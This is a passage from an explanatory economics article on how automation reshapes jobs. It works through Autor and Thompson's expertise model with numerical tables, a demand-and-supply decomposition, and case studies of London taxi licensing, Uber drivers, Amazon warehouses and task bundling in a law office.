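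These are relative effects, not changes in total employment. The data mostly predate generative AI and over-represent professional workers. They suggest that people can shift to other tasks within a job, but they do not show whether people did those tasks better, which the focus mechanism requires, or whether their pay rose.

### When machines reach the last human tasks

A job with many tasks is less likely to disappear. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and that a job disappears only when they can do all of its τ core tasks. If the core tasks are a random selection, the probability of this is β^τ. When machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, they can do 90 per cent of jobs with one core task, 59 per cent of jobs with five and 12 per cent of jobs with twenty. When they can do 99 per cent of all tasks,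 they can do 82 per cent of jobs with twenty. The tasks in a real job often resemble one another, so the formula probably understates the risk to jobs with many tasks.

Firms also have more reason to automate a job's last task than an earlier one. Imas and a co-author imagine a task that would cost $10 million to automate. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm must keep paying someone to do them, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. Imas and the co-author therefore worry more about long-haul truck drivers, who mainly drive, than about management consultants, who usually get higher exposure scores. Their prediction depends on how many of a driver's other duties belong to someone else.

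In the five-task example, a worker with one task left does it at a quality of 5. Replacing the worker with a machine of quality 1 would cut output from 5 to 1, so the firm would do it only if the pay it saved exceeded the value of the lost output plus the rent of another machine. The worker's position can therefore remain strong until shortly before the job disappears.

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds a similar reversal for the whole economy without assuming that output is multiplicative. In this model, production needs two complementary sub-tasks, and people and machines can substitute for each other within a sub-task:

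- While people still do both sub-tasks, adding machines reduces labour's share of income.
- Once machines do all of the first sub-task, people specialise in the second and become the bottleneck. More machines then raise wages, employment and labour's share.
- If machines can also do the second sub-task and become productive enough, labour's share falls towards zero and people work less.

If one sub-task always needs people, wages rise only to a ceiling, because a fixed amount of human work eventually limits production. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages stagnate when tasks are complements, because machines keep spreading to new tasks and the resulting displacement eventually cancels the gain from higher productivity. If tasks substitute for one another easily enough, the spread can stop and wages can keep growing.

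Average pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. Computers eventually do all the work that is essential for growth, and human work then adds to what they produce instead of multiplying it. Average wages are higher than before such AI existed, but no worker can earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of income approaches zero because output keeps growing after wages reach this limit.

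## How automation changes who is qualified to do a job

The O-ring model assumes a worker who can already do every task in the job. Automation changes how much this worker produces, but not who else is qualified. In Autor and Thompson's model in *Expertise*, automation changes both. As in earlier task models, machines displace workers from some tasks and make them more productive at the rest. But once a machine can do a task, workers no longer need the expertise for it, so people who lacked only that expertise can enter the occupation.

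### Ranking workers, tasks and occupations

The model places workers and tasks on the same scale from 0 to 1. A worker of expertise e can do a task of difficulty t only if e ≥ t. Workers are spread evenly along the scale, so the top 40 per cent can do a task of difficulty 0.6. More expert workers can do everything that less expert ones can, so competition is one-way. An accountant can apply for a filing clerk's job, but not the reverse. Autor and Thompson find some support for this in earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that people displaced from routine jobs mainly pushed down the pay of less-educated workers. This is evidence of one-way competition between broad groups, but it does not show that a single scale can rank every skill.

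Each occupation has a label, φ (phi), the difficulty of its hardest task. Occupation φ contains all the ranked tasks from 0 up to φ. It also contains generic tasks, which anyone can do and machines cannot, such as boxing light goods or greeting customers. The quantity of generic tasks is θ(1 − φ), so less demanding occupations have more of them.

Each worker chooses one occupation. Because of bundling, someone with expertise of 0.59 can do almost all of the work in occupation 0.6 but produces nothing there until machines can do its hardest task. Expertise above the requirement doesn't raise output, because everyone who qualifies for an occupation is equally productive in it.

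Machines can do every ranked task up to difficulty I, the level of automation. As technology improves, I rises and machines take on harder tasks. Autor and Thompson chose this order to reflect the idea that automation reaches increasingly specialised human abilities, though they note that the general structure would allow other orders.

When occupations bundle tasks, the same task can appear in many occupations. A task of difficulty 0.4 is the hardest part of occupation 0.4 but one of the easier parts of occupation 0.8. Automating it removes the barrier to entering the first occupation but only a supporting task from the second. Task models without bundling cannot produce this difference, because in them no two skill groups do the same task.

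### What machines and workers produce

The share of an occupation's tasks that machines do is

α(φ) = min{φ, I} / (θ(1 − φ) + φ)

The numerator is the quantity of ranked tasks that machines have taken over, and the denominator is the total quantity of tasks. If θ is 1.5, for example, occupation 0.6 has 0.6 units of ranked tasks and 0.6 of generic ones. Machines do 25 per cent of its tasks when I is 0.3 and 50 per cent when I reaches 0.6. The share then stops rising, because only generic tasks are left. Autor and Thompson assume that θ is above 1, which makes the machines' share larger in more demanding occupations.

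Within an occupation, tasks combine in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. It works like the geometric average in the cautious version of the O-ring model, so leaving any task undone reduces output to zero. Machines then receive a share α of the occupation's revenue and workers receive the rest. A qualified worker with k units of machinery produces

(1/(1 − α))^(1 − α) × (ηk/α)^α

where η is the productivity of a unit of machinery relative to a unit of labour. The first part of the expression is the benefit of having fewer tasks to do. When machines do a quarter of the tasks, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the others.

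The outputs of all occupations combine into one final product. Autor and Thompson assume that these outputs are gross substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution, λ, above 1, so an occupation that becomes more productive earns a larger share of total spending. This assumption rules out saturated markets like those for cloth and steel, where higher productivity eventually reduced the demand for workers.

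The numbers of workers and machines are fixed, which creates a complication. As machines take on more tasks, the same stock of machinery has to cover more work, so wages do not rise automatically. Autor and Thompson therefore require machines to be productive enough. To guarantee their results for every level of automation up to Ī, η must exceed

(workers ÷ machinery) × Ī/(1 − Ī) × exp[(λ/(λ − 1) − Ī)/(1 − Ī)]

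With equal quantities of labour and machinery and a λ of 4, the minimum machine productivity that guarantees higher pay is about 1.9 for automation up to 0.3, 9.4 for automation up to 0.6, and 58 for automation up to 0.8. The condition therefore becomes much harder to meet as automation approaches the most expert work. It is sufficient but not necessary, so pay might still rise with less productive machines.

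### One occupation as automation advances

The table shows how the parts combine in occupation 0.6. It gives approximate solutions of the model for the values from Autor and Thompson's illustration: equal quantities of labour and machinery, θ = 1.5, λ = 4 and η = 15. Pay is in units of the final product, and employment starts at 100.

| Level of automation (I) | Tasks done by machines | Pay in occupation 0.6 | Generic wage | Workers in occupation 0.6 |
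|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 2.60 | 1.81 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 3.66 | 2.31 | 100 |
| Just below 0.6 | 50% | 4.07 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 2.51 | 2.51 | 335 |
| 0.65 | 50% | 2.59 | 2.59 | 260 |

Until I reaches 0.6, only the top 40 per cent of workers qualify. Those with more expertise than the job requires can earn more elsewhere, so only workers with expertise of 0.6 do it. Machines make these workers more productive, and no one else can profitably join them, so their pay rises by more than half between the first row and the third.

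At 0.6, machines can do the occupation's hardest task and only generic tasks remain, so anyone can do the job. People move in from other generic occupations until pay falls to the generic wage, which is what those occupations pay. Pay falls by 38 per cent and employment more than triples. Employment rises this much because, in this example, each 1 per cent fall in pay increases the number of workers employers want by about 2.5 per cent.

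Autor and Thompson prove that the same pattern holds for every occupation that automation reaches within the guaranteed range. In words, their main results are:

- Proposition 1: There is an equilibrium in which everyone whose expertise exceeds I works in the most demanding occupation they can do. Everyone else works in generic occupations. The equilibrium is unique, apart from which of these people does which generic job.
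- Proposition 2: Pay jumps at the boundary. An occupation just above the level of automation pays distinctly more than one just below it, although their requirements were once almost the same.
- Proposition 3: Pay in an occupation rises as automation advances, except for one sudden drop when machines become able to do its hardest task.
- Corollary 2: An occupation that has just opened to everyone employs more people than the occupations that still require expertise.
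- Corollary 3: Employment in an occupation stays constant until it opens, jumps when it does, and then gradually declines.

The pay gap at the boundary arises because generic workers move between generic occupations until all of these pay the same. This leaves few workers in the least productive generic occupations and many in the most productive. An occupation somewhere in between has exactly as many workers as each expert occupation. Machines do less of the work there than in the occupations above the boundary, so with equal staffing an additional worker is worth less. That occupation pays the generic wage, so the generic wage must be lower than pay just above the boundary.

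After an occupation opens, its workforce gradually shrinks because the next occupation to open attracts people from the generic occupations that opened earlier. The next occupation was slightly more demanding, so machines do more of its tasks and make its workers more productive. In the table, occupation 0.6 loses more than a fifth of its enlarged workforce as I rises from 0.6 to 0.65, even though its own tasks do not change.

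### Incumbents and entrants

Automation always increases total output in this model, but it also always makes some people worse off. The next table uses the same values to compare pay before and after I rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Workers | Share of all workers | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Already in generic occupations | 50% | +9% |
| In occupations that open to everyone | 10% | −28 to −31% |
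| In occupations that still require expertise | 40% | +11 to +15% |

The incumbents in the middle row lose because machines can now do every ranked task that they could do, and they cannot work in the harder occupations. Their old occupations employ more people than before, so a count of jobs would show growth in the occupations where incumbents had lost most.

Each entrant gains much less than each incumbent loses. Autor and Thompson are right that opening an occupation raises the wages of entrants and lowers those of incumbents. The incumbents' pay drops at once. The entrants come from other generic jobs, and since all generic jobs pay the same, they get no extra pay for moving. They gain only from a small rise in the generic wage, which goes equally to generic workers who stay where they are. In the example, incumbents lose around 30 per cent, while five times as many people gain 9 per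 cent. The owners of machines do better than either group, as earnings per unit of machinery rise by about half.

When an occupation becomes easier to enter, its average pay could fall for two reasons. Employers might pay existing workers less, or they might pay them the same and hire less expert people at lower wages. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two effects in US data. Both seemed to play a part, but the estimates were too imprecise to say how much each contributed. A fall in average pay therefore doesn't show by itself that existing workers took a pay cut.

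### Removing easy tasks does not shrink the pool

In their summaries for general readers, Autor and Thompson also describe the opposite case. When software removed the easier tasks of accounting clerks, they write in *Beyond Job Displacement*, it raised the barrier to entry, and "fewer workers now may qualify for the job". Thompson told MIT Sloan that automating the easiest task "leads to a narrowing of the pool of people that do it".

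In the formal model, automating an easy task does not reduce the number of people qualified for an occupation. The entry requirement is the occupation's hardest remaining task, and removing an easier one does not change it. In occupation 0.6, the top 40 per cent of workers qualify whether I is 0.3 or 0.5. Machines make these workers more productive, so employers want more of them, and pay rises because their number cannot increase.

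In the model, employment in these occupations stays constant and declines only relative to the occupations that have just opened. The total workforce is fixed, so each occupation that still requires expertise also keeps its share of all jobs. The number of accounting clerks fell by a third while total US employment grew, and the model cannot account for that without some additional change.

The introduction to *Expertise* describes rising requirements as reducing the set of qualified workers. The more careful predictions listed after the model are that higher requirements "fail to raise" employment and lower it only relative to newly opened occupations. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) are also cautious, giving higher wages and either flat or lower employment for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks, all of them inexpert.

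Part of the confusion comes from using two measures of expertise. The model depends on the hardest task, but Autor and Thompson measure the average expertise of an occupation's tasks in their data, and they acknowledge the substitution in a footnote. The two measures can behave quite differently. Suppose a job has four tasks, with difficulties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6:

| Change to the job | Average difficulty | Hardest task | Workers who qualify |
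|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Machines take over the 0.1 task | 0.43 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Machines take over the 0.5 task | 0.30 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Machines take over the 0.6 task | 0.27 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The job gains another 0.5 task | 0.38 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The job gains a 0.8 task | 0.44 | 0.8 | 20% |

All five changes alter the average difficulty of the job's tasks, but only two alter how many people qualify. Removing an expert task (one harder than the job's average) doesn't change who qualifies if a harder task remains. Fewer people qualify only in the last row, where the job gains a task harder than any it had before.

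Many jobs gain tasks as they lose others. Proofreaders began to help more with the writing as software took over spell-checking. If that work was harder than anything they had done before, some people who could once have been proofreaders would no longer qualify. Autor and Thompson's formal model leaves out new tasks, but in analyzing the data they assume that adding an expert task has the same kind of effect as removing an inexpert one. This is true by definition for average expertise, but it need not hold for the number of people who qualify.

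Warehouse work illustrates the same difficulty. Autor and Thompson suggest that Amazon's inventory systems first removed the more expert parts of the job, and that its robots may now reverse the effect by removing the physical parts. This could not happen in the formal model, because machines never do generic tasks and an occupation that has opened stays open. Robots could make warehouse jobs harder to get if they brought technical duties that most current workers could not do. If they only reduced lifting and carrying, the same number of people would qualify.

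Employers might also become more selective. A firm may tolerate a clerk who is slow at difficult problems when these take up an hour a day, but not when they fill the whole day. This would better support the popular account, but it requires qualified workers to differ in how well they do the hard tasks. In the model, they all produce the same amount.

### Licences that outlast the task

In the model, an occupation opens to less skilled workers as soon as machines can do its hardest task. In practice, a licence may still require people to prove they can do that task themselves. Employers can also keep people out by still asking for a degree or other credential, whether out of habit or because it makes applicants easier to sort.

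In the earlier example, if the law still required expertise of 0.6 after machines had made it unnecessary, employment in the occupation would stay at 100 instead of rising to 335. Its workers would still earn 62 per cent more than the generic wage, and customers would pay about 27 per cent more for their output than if anyone could enter the occupation. The extra pay would then come from the scarcity of licences, because machines would be doing the task that once justified it.

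Drivers of London's black cabs must pass a test called the Knowledge, which dates from 1865. According to TfL (2025), the transport authority that licenses them, candidates study 320 routes and learn 6,000 points of interest, as well as the streets within six miles of Charing Cross. Satellite navigation can now find a route for anyone with a phone, and Euronews (2018) described it as having made these studies "somewhat obsolete". But drivers must still qualify, which took the average candidate 5.25 years in 2020 and three years in 2025, after TfL had streamlined the process.

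New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission responded differently to the same technology. It cut most of the geography from its exam for yellow-cab drivers, keeping only ten questions on finding the way with a map. A spokesman called the change a "practical modernization", according to CBS News' *Geography Questions Take Back Seat On NYC Yellow Cab Exam* (2015). So when a job stops requiring a skill can depend as much on a regulator as on the machine that replaces the skill.

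Londoners who want to drive for a living can avoid the Knowledge by becoming private hire drivers, who take only pre-booked passengers, including those who book through apps such as Uber. The numbers of licensed drivers in the two trades have been:

| | March 2020 | January 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers | 22,409 | 16,919 | 15,938 |
| Private hire drivers | 111,590 | 107,884 | 105,607 |

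Between 2020 and 2026 the number of taxi drivers fell by 29 per cent and the number of private hire drivers by 5 per cent. The figures for 2020 and 2025 come from TfL's *Appendix 4* (2025). Those for 2026 come from two reports of TfL's weekly counts in the trade publication TaxiPoint: *Is there light at the end of the tunnel?* (2026) for taxis and *TfL private hire driver numbers show signs of stabilising* (2026) for private hire.

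The number of taxi drivers in London fell after navigation became easy, whereas under the model without licences it would have grown. Most people who drive passengers in London now work in private hire, which doesn't require them to navigate from memory. The Knowledge is probably part of the reason. The Greater London Authority's *Taxi & Private Hire plans in the spotlight* (2025) lists barriers associated with it among the causes of a 34.5 per cent fall in the number of licensed taxis over ten years. Applications to take the test rose from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first eleven months of 2025, while the time needed to qualify was falling, although some recovery after the pandemic was likely anyway.

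The comparison can't show how many more taxi drivers London would have without the test, because the licence's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Taxis are expensive to buy and run, the pandemic sped up a decline that had already begun, and app-based companies changed how people book a ride. The Knowledge may also still have some value, since TfL argues that it lets drivers visualise the quickest route.

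The licence also didn't protect incumbents as the calculation for occupation 0.6 would suggest. Black-cab drivers told Euronews in 2018 that they were working longer hours to earn the same money as years earlier, while passengers put off by their higher fares turned to Uber. A licence can keep people out of an occupation without stopping customers from buying a close substitute, so it protects pay better when it covers the substitutes too.

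Medical licences often reserve certain tasks for doctors. Autor and Thompson expect a dispute over this if AI takes over more diagnosis. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants could then treat patients whom only doctors may treat now, and earn more for it, but "medical guilds will surely try to block their path". If the guilds succeed, AI could take over diagnosis, the hardest task, without any change in who is allowed to do the rest.

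## Adding the demand and supply effects together

When automation shifts both demand and supply, the two effects may push pay or employment in opposite directions, so the outcome depends on their relative size. A small model can combine the two effects.

The model measures every change in natural logarithms. A log change of 0.05 is close to 5 per cent, but the two diverge for large changes: +0.69 is a doubling and −0.69 is a halving. Four numbers determine the result:

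- a is the demand shift, at a given wage.
- b is the supply shift, at a given wage.
- d is the elasticity of labour demand. If pay rises by 1 per cent, employers want d per cent fewer workers.
- s is the elasticity of labour supply. If pay rises by 1 per cent, s per cent more people offer to work.

If Δln w is the change in pay and Δln L the change in employment, the solution takes four steps:

1. The number of workers employers want changes by a − d·Δln w.
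2. The number of people offering to work changes by b + s·Δln w.
3. Pay settles where these changes are equal, so Δln w = (a − b)/(s + d).
4. Putting this back into either expression gives Δln L = (s·a + d·b)/(s + d).

Suppose automation reduces the demand for workers in three jobs by the same amount, a = −0.10, and both elasticities are 1. The jobs differ only in what happens to supply.

| What happens to entry | Supply shift (b) | Change in pay | Change in employment |
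|---|---|---|---|
| The same people qualify | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Machines take the hardest task, so more people qualify | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| The job gains a harder task, so fewer people qualify | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

The three jobs would get the same exposure score, and employers' total spending on wages falls by 0.10 in each. When d is 1, the supply shift affects only how that loss is split between lower pay and fewer jobs.

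### When each effect dominates

The next table covers every case in which both curves move. If only one moves, the results are the same as for the town of clerks at the start.

| Demand | Supply | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises if demand grows more than supply | Rises |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | Rises if s × the demand shift exceeds d × the supply shift |
| Falls | Rises | Falls | Rises if d × the supply shift exceeds s × the demand shift |
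| Falls | Falls | Rises if supply shrinks more than demand | Falls |

Whether pay rises or falls depends only on which shift is larger. The elasticities affect the size of the change but not its direction. Employment changes by a weighted average of the two shifts, with a weight of s/(s + d) on the demand shift and d/(s + d) on the supply shift.

The weights can determine whether employment rises or falls. For the job whose hardest task goes to a machine, a = −0.10 and b = +0.20. If s is 4 and d is 1, employment falls by 0.04, even though the supply shift is twice as large as the demand shift, because many workers leave when pay drops. If d is 4 and s is 1, employment rises by 0.14 because employers respond strongly to the lower wage. Pay falls by 0.06 in both cases.

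### Working backwards from the two groups of clerks

The same equations can run in reverse. Given the observed changes in pay and employment, and a guess at the elasticities, the shifts must have been

a = Δln L + d·Δln w and b = Δln L − s·Δln w

For accounting clerks, Autor and Thompson's figures give a log change of −0.38 in employment and +0.33 in pay. For inventory clerks the changes are +1.01 and −0.14. With both elasticities set to 1, the implied shifts are:

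| | Demand shift (a) | Supply shift (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −0.05 | −0.71 |
| Inventory clerks | +0.87 | +1.15 |
| Accounting clerks, relative to the whole economy | −0.73 | −0.93 |
| Inventory clerks, relative to the whole economy | +0.19 | +0.93 |

This calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate. It uses an elasticity of 1 because that is a convenient round number, and the shifts include the effects of everything that changed these jobs over 38 years, including population growth and online shopping.

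Taken at face value, the first two rows mean that, at a given wage, about half as many people were willing and able to work as accounting clerks in 2018 as in 1980, while employers wanted only about 5 per cent fewer. For inventory clerks, supply roughly tripled and demand more than doubled. If only supply had changed, their pay would have fallen by 44 per cent and their numbers would have risen by 78 per cent. Their pay actually fell much less and their numbers rose much more, which suggests that growing demand also increased the number of inventory clerks.

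The lower two rows subtract the growth in average pay and total employment. Average log pay rose by 0.06 a decade, or about 0.23 over the whole period, and US civilian employment grew from about 99 million to 156 million, a log change of 0.45. Demand for accounting clerks fell far behind demand for other workers, while demand for inventory clerks grew only slightly faster than average.

Even that slight lead depends on the elasticity. The next table recalculates the relative shifts, using the number in the left column as d in the demand columns and s in the supply columns.

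| Elasticity | Demand, accounting | Demand, inventory | Supply, accounting | Supply, inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.78 | +0.38 | −0.88 | +0.75 |
| 1 | −0.73 | +0.19 | −0.93 | +0.93 |
| 2 | −0.62 | −0.17 | −1.03 | +1.30 |
| 3 | −0.52 | −0.54 | −1.13 | +1.67 |

The supply shifts have the same signs whatever the value of d, because pay and employment moved in opposite directions in both occupations. But demand for inventory clerks grew faster than average only if d is below about 1.5. The conclusion that demand for them grew in absolute terms is more secure, because it holds unless d is above 7.

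Autor and Thompson's results for 303 occupations offer a rough guide to realistic values of d and s. Where a change in expertise raised an occupation's pay by 1 per cent, employment fell by about 2.9 per cent. Where a change in the number of tasks raised pay by 1 per cent, employment rose by about 4.3 per cent. If expertise shifts only supply and task quantity shifts only demand, the elasticities d and s are about 2.9 and 4.3. With these values, relative demand for both groups of clerks fell by a little over 0.5, as we would expect if computers took a similar amount of work from each. The match is suggestive, but the reasoning is partly circular because it assumes the theory that the clerks are supposed to illustrate.

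The reclassification of stock clerks in the 2000 census is a more serious problem. If the harmonised data include all the former handlers and baggers, the inventory clerks' demand and supply shifts are both too high by about 0.60. With elasticities of 1, correcting for this would lower their relative demand shift from +0.19 to −0.41 and their supply shift from +0.93 to +0.33. More people would still have been available for the work, but relative demand for it would have fallen.

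Supply can also shift for reasons other than workers' qualifications. Accounting clerks would have become scarcer at a given wage if people who used to take these jobs had found better openings elsewhere. This may be part of the explanation, because removing easy tasks does not by itself disqualify anyone in Autor and Thompson's formal model.

### Taxi drivers

Two technologies changed taxi driving within a few years of each other. Satellite navigation should have increased the supply of drivers. Ride-hailing apps increased demand and also made it easier to become a driver. When demand and supply both increase, the number of drivers must rise, but pay can rise or fall.

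Autor's US figures fit this case, since the number of drivers rose 249 per cent while wages stagnated. If pay did not change at all, demand and supply must have grown equally, whatever their elasticities, to about three and a half times their original levels. Thompson's explanation to MIT Sloan covers only navigation, so it leaves out the growth in demand.

The timing also suggests that navigation did little on its own. TomTom released its first navigator in 2002, according to Prospect's *You have reached your destination*. Yet *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) uses tax records to show that the number of self-employed taxi and limousine drivers in the United States grew only slowly until 2013. The number then more than tripled by 2016 and was more than six times its 2013 level by 2019, as Uber spread from the largest cities to smaller ones.

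London followed a similar course. Transport for London's *Licensing information* (2025) puts the number of private hire drivers at 59,191 in 2009/10 and 65,656 in 2013/14, a rise of 11 per cent in four years. Over the next three years the number rose by 79 per cent, to 117,712. Black-cab drivers, who still had to memorise the streets, numbered about 25,000 throughout and began a long decline afterwards.

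Navigation may still have been necessary for this growth, since a newcomer who doesn't know the city could hardly drive for Uber without it. Early devices were poor substitutes for an experienced driver. Prospect reports that cabbies were still winning races across London against drivers who used satnavs after a large private hire firm had launched its own app. In many cities, limits on the number of taxis would have kept new drivers out however good the maps were.

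Taxi drivers need to know where to find passengers as well as which routes to take. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* examines a system that directs drivers towards streets where it predicts high demand. The system reduced the time spent looking for passengers only for less skilled drivers, and narrowed the productivity gap between them and skilled drivers by 14 per cent.

The best evidence on what happened to existing drivers also comes from Abraham and colleagues. They linked the tax records of self-employed people to records of wages from other jobs for 2010 to 2016, and compared metropolitan areas by how long Uber had operated there. They followed people who were already driving in 2009 and 2010, and divided them into low earners (less than $12,000 a year from driving) and high earners. The table gives the estimated effects four years after Uber's arrival, except in the top row.

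| | Cities with no limit on taxi numbers | Cities with a limit, except New York | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the rate of new entry for each year of Uber, relative to the average rate | 65% | 78% | 53% |
| Rise in low earners' yearly chance of leaving the trade | 6.6 points | about 4.4 points | about 1.3 points |
| Yearly earnings of low earners who stayed | down just over $600 | little change | somewhat higher |
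| Yearly earnings of high earners who stayed | down about $1,200 | down about a third as much | somewhat higher |

High earners in cities without limits lost almost 7 per cent of their 2010 earnings. Their hourly pay may have fallen further. Abraham and colleagues estimate from drivers' claimed expenses that incumbents in these cities drove about 80 more miles a week, although they regard this estimate as only suggestive.

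New York is the most useful comparison for the supply side. Uber drivers there needed a licence from the city's taxi commission, which required a 24-hour course, an exam and a medical test. Entry rose less than elsewhere, and incumbents did not lose earnings. The other cities with limits are harder to explain by supply alone, because entry rose at least as much as in cities without limits but incumbents lost less. In the model, that combination requires a larger rise in demand, which is plausible if the limits had left many passengers without a taxi. However, the difference in entry between the two groups of cities was not statistically significant.

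Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) found larger losses in an earlier study, *Drivers of disruption*. They compared cities before and after Uber arrived and found that incumbent drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent relative to earnings in cities Uber had not reached, with no significant change in how much they worked. The Oxford Martin School (2017), describing a working-paper version, says the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50 per cent and that the fall in pay was among salaried drivers. Abraham and colleagues object that salaried drivers were a small minority, about 42,000 people in 2010 compared with 163,000 self-employed, and that people often misreport their earnings in household surveys. Their own data follow the same individuals over time, so their smaller figure is the better guide to what incumbents lost.

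Drivers' pay didn't rise despite the large growth in demand, partly because the supply of Uber drivers is very elastic. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) studied the effects of Uber raising its fares. Drivers at first earned more per hour, so they worked longer, while the higher fares put off some passengers. Drivers then spent more of their time without a passenger, and within about two months their hourly earnings were back near the old level. When s is large, extra demand brings in more hours and more drivers but hardly raises pay.

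Counts of drivers exaggerate how much the work has grown. In the US tax records, people who started driving in 2011 made an average of $7,190 from it that year, after expenses. Those who started in 2016 averaged only $2,110, and three-quarters of them also had a wage or salary that year. Licence counts in England also overstate the growth. *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England, 2024 (revised)* (Department for Transport, 2024) reports 381,100 driver licences in 2024, 57 per cent more than in 2005. But in a household survey cited in the same release, only about 133,000 people called driving their current occupation in 2024, down from between 160,000 and 214,000 in 2009 to 2019. Licences had risen to 417,300 by April 2026, according to TaxiPoint's *London taxi retirement timebomb* (2026), with private hire again responsible for the increase.

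### Amazon warehouses

In Amazon's warehouses, software took over the more expert tasks first. Autor and Thompson quote an undercover worker who said in 2013, "we are machines, we are robots". Online shopping was also raising demand for warehouse workers, so the demand and supply curves both shifted outwards, as they did for taxi drivers. Amazon's US workforce has more than tripled since 2018, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon reportedly plans to replace 500,000 jobs with robots to cut costs*. Nusca (2025), in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*, puts it at almost 1.2 million.

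Robots are now taking over the simpler physical work. According to Fortune (2025), internal documents obtained by the New York Times describe Amazon's goal of automating about 75 per cent of its operations, which could let it avoid some 600,000 future hires. These are jobs that would not be created, rather than dismissals. The New York Times' *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* suggests that the remaining roles could become "more technical, higher paid and more scarce".

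The model shows how much would have to change for that prediction to come true. Suppose Amazon would have grown from 1.2 million workers to 1.8 million without robots, but with them needs only 1.2 million. Demand for workers is then a third lower than it would have been, so a is about −0.41. Whatever the elasticities, pay rises only if supply shrinks by more than demand, so more than a third of the people who would have been able and willing to do warehouse work at a given wage would have to be unqualified for the new jobs or unwilling to do them. Removing heavy work would, if anything, allow more people to do the jobs, so the jobs would also have to gain demanding technical duties.

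Demand for workers might also fall by less than the documents imply. Fortune reports a prediction that a highly automated warehouse could still employ a thousand people or more, because robots let it handle more orders, which creates more errors for people to fix. Robots also need maintenance, and that work pays better than the average warehouse job. But Acemoglu told The New York Times that if the plans succeed, Amazon will become "a net job destroyer" and other companies will copy its methods.

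Even if average pay in the warehouses rose, that might only be because Amazon employed fewer pickers and more technicians, and the technicians might not be former pickers.

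## When jobs are redrawn, skills differ in kind, and expertise must be learned

If robots create maintenance work in a warehouse, Amazon must decide whether to add it to the pickers' jobs or hire separate technicians. Autor and Thompson's model can't represent this choice because it assumes that tasks never move from one job to another. It also assumes that all workers can be ranked on a single scale and that each has a fixed amount of expertise. Other economists have built models without these assumptions, and some of the original predictions don't hold in them.

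### Why employers combine tasks in one job

In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage observed that dividing work among several people lets the employer pay for each skill only where the work needs it. Someone who does every task in a job must be able to do the hardest one, so the employer pays that person the same high rate for the easy ones. But dividing work also creates extra work, because whoever takes over a task must find out what the previous person did and why.

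Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a labour market in which a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Firms draw the boundaries between jobs to balance the cost of using highly paid workers for easy work against the loss of context when work passes from one worker to another.

A made-up law office shows how automation can move the boundary between two jobs. Each week the office needs 10 hours of legal advice and 30 hours of document preparation. Lawyers, who can do both, earn $60 an hour, and assistants, who can only prepare documents, earn $20. Dividing the work between them also costs $700 a week in briefings and corrections. Free software then does 20 of the 30 hours of document preparation.

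| Weekly cost | Lawyer does everything | Lawyer and assistant divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $2,400 | $1,900 |
| After automation | $1,200 | $1,500 |

Before automation, the office does better with an assistant. Afterwards, it is cheaper for the lawyer to do the remaining 10 hours of document work, so the assistant's job disappears even though machines have taken over only two-thirds of it. This result depends on the cost of handing work over. If that cost fell in proportion to the document work, to about $233, dividing the work would cost $1,033 and the office would keep an assistant for 10 hours a week.

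In Gans's model, the effect on a job also depends on how people use the machine. If the machine has a standard interface, so that anyone can pass work to it and take work back, automating a task in the middle of a job tends to split the job in two. If running the machine requires knowledge of the particular case, the person with that knowledge may take on more tasks. Protecting a senior job can therefore eliminate a junior one. For example, a rule that only lawyers may run the drafting software would keep the lawyer employed but take away the assistant's work.

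AI can redraw jobs without automating anything. Suppose handovers in the law office would have cost $1,500 a week, so the lawyer did everything. If AI case summaries cut that cost to $900, the office would save money by hiring an assistant, even though people would still do all 40 hours of work.

Autor and Thompson's prediction that losing a job's hardest task lowers its pay still holds in this setting if the price of each level of expertise stays the same, because the wage then changes only when the job's most expert task changes. (Their prediction that pay rises when machines take over easier tasks works through higher productivity, which changes the price of expertise.) But a job can now gain or lose its hardest task because the firm has reorganised, even if no machine can do that task. Gans points out that a skill with no effect on pay before AI could become the main influence on pay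 afterwards.

Predictions about employment are less certain. In Autor and Thompson's model, an occupation that loses only easy tasks keeps all its workers. But when firms can redraw jobs, the same automation can merge two occupations into one.

A large change in workers' tasks is also weak evidence that firms have become much more efficient. Firms tend to set the boundary between two jobs close to where total cost is lowest, and small shifts in the boundary around that point barely change the cost. In Gans's model, a gradual improvement in technology can therefore change an occupation's tasks noticeably, even though redrawing the jobs itself saves very little.

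### Weak and strong bundles

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) study jobs with two tasks, one of which AI can do. AI can either help a worker with that task or do it alone, leaving the worker with the other. They call a job a weak bundle if the tasks are cheap to separate and a strong bundle if they are expensive to separate. In a weak bundle, AI takes over the task and the job becomes narrower, which reduces the demand for workers if customers' demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, AI improves the worker's performance, but the worker still does the whole job and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

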